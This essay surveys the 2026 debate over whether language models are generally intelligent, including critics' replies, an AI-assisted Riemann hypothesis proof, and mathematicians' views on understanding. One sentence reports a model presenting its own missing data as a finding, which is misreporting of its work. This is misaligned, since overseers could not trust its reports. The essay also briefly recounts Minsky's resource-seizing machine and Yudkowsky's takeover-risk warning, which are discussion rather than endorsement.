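*Nature* also published a short reply by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, the behavioural scientist Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus. Their longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores for general intelligence. A benchmark isolates a narrow skill and leaves out most of the complications of real life. Companies also train their models on benchmark questions or very similar material, so a model may do well on the test and badly in a slightly different situation.

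A 1964 experiment has been used to illustrate the gap between behaviour and understanding. Pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. They also succeeded with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly.

A more recent study, co-written by Quattrociocchi, compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently even when the researchers had told them the information was uncertain. This is better evidence than the pigeons because it identifies when models should do worse than people who otherwise agree with them.

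Later results partly support each side. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to attribute to training on the test. But in Epoch AI's office tasks, Astra presented its own missing data as a finding, a mistake much like the one Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' history of the term "AGI" is less convincing. They say that it originally meant robust, flexible competence in many environments, and that later writers weakened it, partly by redefining it in economic terms. But Mark Gubrud originally used the term for systems that could replace human minds in industry and the military, which is already close to an economic definition. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also use economic evidence themselves, citing an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years and saying that few firms report meaningful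 returns. Low returns would be somewhat surprising if AI were generally intelligent, but they might also mean that firms adopt new tools slowly.

Marcus had set out his standard years earlier in *no virginia agi is not imminent*, which defined AGI as flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. When Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said that AGI was already here, Marcus (2023) rejected that claim too in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

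### Whether people and models are both black boxes

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) of the University of Florence objected to treating people and language models as two black boxes that we can judge only by their output. Vannacci argued that only the human mind is a black box. Because we don't fully know how brains produce thought, we have no rival explanation when we call someone intelligent. But we know how language models work, since people built them to predict the next piece of text by statistical optimisation, and Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence.

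Vannacci is right that knowing where a machine came from can change what we can infer from its behaviour. If a program had its exam answers stored in advance, we could learn nothing about its ability to reason from a perfect score. But engineers can know how they trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem. In Johnson's article, Bergen similarly says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

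The two kinds of explanation can also both be true. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring those that helped their owners to reproduce, yet people can still understand things. Likewise, saying that a model was trained to predict text may explain how it acquired an ability, but not what the ability is.

In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an Italian essay expanding on the letter, Vannacci says that to change his mind, someone would have to show that a model's behaviour can't be traced entirely to its generative mechanism. He doesn't regard this as impossible in principle, but it is hard to see how any machine could meet this condition, since its mechanism produces everything it does. The same rule would have an odd consequence for people, because human behaviour would no longer be evidence of intelligence if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. So although Vannacci asks for evidence,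 his disagreement with Chen and colleagues is about the concept of intelligence.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised an older objection on Daily Nous. It concerns an imagined machine that stores every possible typed conversation, with a sensible reply for each point in it. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It could pass any test conducted by keyboard, but Maudlin says that nobody would call the machine intelligent, only the people who wrote its replies.

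This shows that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee an intelligent machine, so the informal definition that Chen and colleagues start from can't be right as it stands. Their inference is less affected. A detective can rightly conclude that the butler did it even though an identical twin is conceivable, and a look-up table couldn't plausibly explain what real models do. To cover inputs of just 100 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, the table would need 10^400 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Most of those entries would be gibberish, but the table would still be far too large without them.

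Maudlin replies that once we admit that an unintelligent system could produce the behaviour, how large that system must be is an open question, and that language models prove it needn't be larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Maudlin's other argument is stronger. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more carefully if they know that someone has been stocking shops with convincing fakes. Similarly, he says, we attribute intelligence to other people because we have reason to think they produce their answers much as we do. We have less reason to think this about a machine that never grew up or went to school. He would more readily attribute intelligence to a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

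Maudlin and Chen's group disagree about what counts as evidence. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to people and machines, while Maudlin thinks a fair standard has to take account of everything we know about both. He also admits that we don't understand how humans think, which makes his own test hard to apply. Researchers can study how a language model works internally, but they can't yet say whether this resembles human thinking closely enough, or how close the resemblance would have to be.

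Objections like these long predate language models. The philosopher Ned Block published a well-known version of the look-up table argument in 1981, so Maudlin can't fairly be accused of inventing it to exclude the latest machines.

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the comment, rejects the question itself. It calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the more radical view that not even humans have general intelligence, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

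### Their explanation of the resistance

Chen and colleagues also tried to explain why so many people reject their conclusion. They partly blame confusion, since people often mix up general intelligence with superintelligence, and AI companies set standards based on profit. They also think emotion plays a part. Belkin told Johnson that the subject is emotionally charged because it challenges the belief that only humans are intelligent. In their comment, Chen and colleagues compare this challenge with the discoveries of Copernicus and Darwin. They also cite what Turing called the "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate, and write that one can "sympathize with the worry without treating it as an argument".

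The comment gives no data on how often this happens, and fear is a poor explanation of the replies described above. Conner said explicitly that he was disputing the quality of the arguments and not denying that language models are generally intelligent, and a critic trying to avoid that conclusion would have little reason to leave it open.

The explanation also covers only one side of the dispute. A linguist who studies language models has reason to hope the models are a new kind of mind, because that would make the research more important. People may also enjoy announcing a revolution on the scale of Copernicus's.

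Philosophers reached opposite conclusions. Two of the comment's four authors are philosophers, and so are many of its critics. Under *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a post on Leiter Reports, another philosophy blog, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the claim had been true for more than two years. The next commenter answered, "No, of course not. For god's sake."

### Famous problems in mathematics

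Mathematicians were concerned less with what AI could do than with how it was changing their subject. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe how quickly the results came. In May 2026, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof in September and hundreds of further solutions in October.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao was among them. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They see solving problems as only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

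Solved famous problems used to be a good proxy for how much mathematicians understand, which is harder to measure. Anyone who solved a problem that no one else could solve had to find new ideas, and other mathematicians could then learn them. If a company can obtain the solution without anyone learning the ideas, a list of solved problems is no longer a good measure of mathematicians' understanding.

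The hardest test of this view came on 20 November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a 1 in ln(*x*) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis says that the number of primes up to *n* never differs from this prediction by much more than the square root of *n*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the prediction is about 78,627. The error of about 129 is well below the square root of a million, which is 1,000.

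Alpöge and Claude also wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This version is 17.4 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have verified the proof.

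### Whether a proof has to be understood

De Toffoli and Duede, who work on the philosophy of mathematics and science, say that mathematicians value proofs because anyone with the right training can, in principle, work through one alone and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. For most of history, proving a new theorem also required understanding the ideas that make it true. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want a proof to be intelligible to humans and shareable between them, as well as correct.

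A proof of 17.4 million lines seems to fail this condition, since people have to trust the computer that checked it. But mathematicians already trust one another a good deal, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a twentieth-century theorem, takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and hardly anyone has mastered all of it. Human proofs also contain gaps and small mistakes, which a computer check is meant to prevent.

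Aaronson mentions past faults in Lean's core program that allowed proofs that 0 = 1. But he also observes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted, while several without one have.

The Riemann proof also gave people at least some understanding. Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in part, describes ideas that other mathematicians can study. In the 1960s Sergei Stepanov found a way to prove an easier version of the hypothesis by counting how many times an equation's solutions are repeated. This method is hard to imitate with whole numbers because it relies on something like taking their derivatives. Claude suggested replacing the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to a million, the chain would have about a thousand links. Alpöge expects other mathematicians to simplify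 the argument massively, perhaps very soon.

Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he expects to take years. So the Riemann proof might provide little understanding in 2026 but a great deal in 2030. On De Toffoli and Duede's account, the same 17.4 million lines could then become a proof without changing. It seems more natural to say that the theorem was proved in 2026 and understood later.

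### What mathematicians wanted before AI succeeded

According to the records, mathematicians had been talking about the importance of understanding for decades before machines started to solve their problems. A critic might otherwise suspect that they discovered it only afterwards.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand cases and had a computer check them. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the reliance on a computer. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the concept of proof, since nobody could survey the whole argument. In 1990 the mathematician Paul Halmos complained that the proof depended on an oracle and hoped someone would find a proof a couple of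 pages long.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote about the controversy over the proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that it showed "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He wrote that mathematicians should judge their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

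Thurston learned this early in his career. In the 1970s he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the field. They advised students to stay away because he was "cleaning it out". Thurston didn't think the subject was exhausted. He had published his results in a form few people could absorb, and had left other mathematicians little to contribute. The Fields medallists say AI companies are doing something similar.

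In 1993 the mathematician Ronald Graham told *Scientific American* that it would be very discouraging if a computer could one day confirm the Riemann hypothesis but add that "you won't be able to understand the proof". He raised this concern 33 years before anyone might have used it as an excuse to reject a claim of AGI.

But mathematicians have always had aims besides understanding. Aaronson quotes David Hilbert, who said that if he woke after a thousand years, he would first ask whether someone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert didn't mention asking whether anyone understood why it was true. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving it, and many Fields Medals have gone to people who settled famous questions. Mathematicians said they wanted understanding but gave many prizes for solutions, perhaps because the two had nearly always come together.

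This largely clears the medallists of the charge of moving the goalposts. Mathematicians had already stated that understanding was an aim, and the medallists have an independent reason to stress it now, since AI produces solutions without the learning that used to accompany them. De Toffoli and Duede are more open to the charge. They write that the flood of formal proofs by AI might lead mathematicians "to articulate a new ideal for mathematical proofs", and the website's introduction to their article calls their definition of proof radical and new. Tymoczko had raised a similar condition in 1979, but mathematicians later accepted the four-colour theorem. The record therefore gives more support to treating understanding as a goal of mathematics than to making it part of the definition of proof.

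The medallists' complaint is about what mathematics is for, and they did not deny that AI is intelligent either. Someone could agree with the whole complaint and also think that Claude is AGI, since a machine can understand a theorem without helping people understand it.

### The human guide and the warning sign

Marcus drew a conclusion about AGI itself from the Riemann proof. He argued that Alpöge's guidance showed that AGI had not arrived.

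Alpöge contributed a good deal. By his own account, he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the real situation that resembled that setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November.

The guidance matters if AGI has to work on its own, as in OpenAI's charter. Marcus had demanded this before November. In February he and his co-authors listed autonomous pursuit of goals among the original standards for AGI, and complained that language models rely on people to formulate their tasks and correct them. He also argued in February that AI had solved only isolated problems, some of them neglected because they were obscure. That argument no longer holds, because the Riemann hypothesis is neither obscure nor neglected.

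The guidance means that this proof isn't evidence that Claude can do such work alone, but it doesn't show that Claude can't. Doctoral students usually get their problem and many of their early ideas from a supervisor, and nobody doubts that they have general intelligence. A better test would be to give a model another famous problem with no hints and see how far it gets.

The same event alarmed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at building AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which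 isn't yet a weapon but shows that the process works.

Naming the problem in advance prevents people from choosing an example to fit the result. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 famous problems. The chance that it solves at least one is over 99%, so a success that someone picks out afterwards proves little. But it has only a 5% chance of solving a particular problem named beforehand. Yudkowsky can therefore reasonably treat the Riemann proof as stronger evidence than earlier successes, which might have come on problems that happened to suit AI.

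The quotation doesn't identify who had named the Riemann hypothesis, or how many had named something else. The hypothesis does appear in older warnings about AI. In a thought experiment by Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers. But the machine in this story is dangerous because it pursues a harmless goal too far, and Minsky doesn't treat a successful proof as a sign of danger. A dated list of warnings that named such a sign, whether the Riemann hypothesis or another problem, would make Yudkowsky's point much easier to check.

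The proof was a surprise. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected it around 2035 a week earlier, and in the 2040s back in July. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters rarely update their numbers, so they probably expected it somewhat sooner than those dates.

### Money, professional identity and prior theory

Money explains little of the disagreement among the philosophers, because people in similar jobs disagreed and most of them had nothing to sell. It may still explain what some executives say, and it has some relevance to mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede say that people hoping to enter the profession are particularly worried about whether anyone will need them. If mathematicians talked about understanding because they feared for their jobs, students should care about understanding more than medallists, who already have secure careers.

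Professional identity, the part of people's sense of self that comes from their work, might matter even to someone whose salary is safe. Turing suspected something similar. *By reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent*, another blog post about the *Nature* comment, quotes a lecture from about 1951 in which he expected great opposition to thinking machines from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job", though he thought they would probably be mistaken.

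The comments on Leiter Reports partly fit this explanation, because scholars often judged AI by their own work. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs the blog, wrote that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Another scholar had asked ChatGPT for the insights in an unfinished project on philosophy and poetry, and was satisfied that it couldn't find them. These scholars may have been protecting what makes their work special. But people also know their own subject best, so they notice mistakes there that they would miss elsewhere.

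Researchers could separate the effects of knowledge and identity by having lawyers and philosophers grade unsigned work in both fields, some of it written by AI. If only knowledge mattered, the lawyers would be better than the philosophers at finding real flaws in legal work, whoever wrote it. If the lawyers also graded legal work more harshly when they wrongly believed a machine had written it, identity would be a better explanation.

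Identity is a weaker explanation for what the mathematicians conceded. The Fields medallists have built their lives on solving problems that others couldn't, and they accepted that AI can now do the same. Alpöge praised Claude in the same letter that described the end of the Riemann problem as the loss of a guiding light. All of them had much of their identity at stake, yet they admitted what AI had done. This resembles Santoro and Monin's experiments, in which news about AI made people value distinctively human traits more but did not make them value logic less. The mathematicians may now talk about understanding more than they used to, even though they always cared about it.

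Professional identity is easier to see in the rules for credit. The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines that researchers drew up in June, asks people to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Naming a human author doesn't make a proof any clearer. Mathematicians may want a person to answer for mistakes, but they may also be defining who belongs to their profession. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician, has a 940-page manuscript that attempts a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he says is far from ready. If he completes it and few people can follow it, mathematicians will be able to compare how they receive two difficult proofs, one by a person and one largely by a machine. If they welcome Masullo's more warmly, that would suggest they care about who does the mathematics as well as how well they understand it.

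The theories that the leading participants already held are the best predictor of their positions. Chen and colleagues think intelligence depends on what a system can do, so they treat impressive performance as strong evidence. Maudlin and Vannacci think it also depends on how the system does it, so they give the same performance much less weight. Marcus has demanded flexibility and reliability for years, and Yudkowsky has expected AI to become dangerous for even longer. Each of them interpreted the events of 2026 largely in line with their earlier views.

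Part of this pattern arises because people with well-known opinions are the ones others quote. A long-held theory may still be right, and it matters more whether its holders use it to make predictions that could fail. One commenter on Leiter Reports made such a prediction in February. He argued that language models can fill in gaps between things they have seen but can't go beyond them, and wrote that there was "no reason to expect" them to produce original proofs or a song like "Eleanor Rigby". Nine months later a language model had supplied a central idea in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He could now give up the theory, or say that the proof only filled a gap between known ideas. The second answer would be hard to refute because, as another commenter had already warned, it is very hard to distinguish filling gaps from going beyond them in systems trained on so much text.

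Researchers could test how much prior theory matters by using opinions that philosophers recorded before ChatGPT. In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers on many questions, including theories of consciousness and whether future AI systems could be conscious. People who explain consciousness by what a system does will often explain intelligence the same way, though the two are different. Researchers could ask the same philosophers whether Astra is AGI and how much AI threatens the work they value. If the 2020 answers predicted the verdicts on Astra, and the sense of threat didn't improve the prediction, identity would explain little of the disagreement. The most useful philosophers to interview would be those whose verdicts didn't match their old theories, because something else must have changed their minds.
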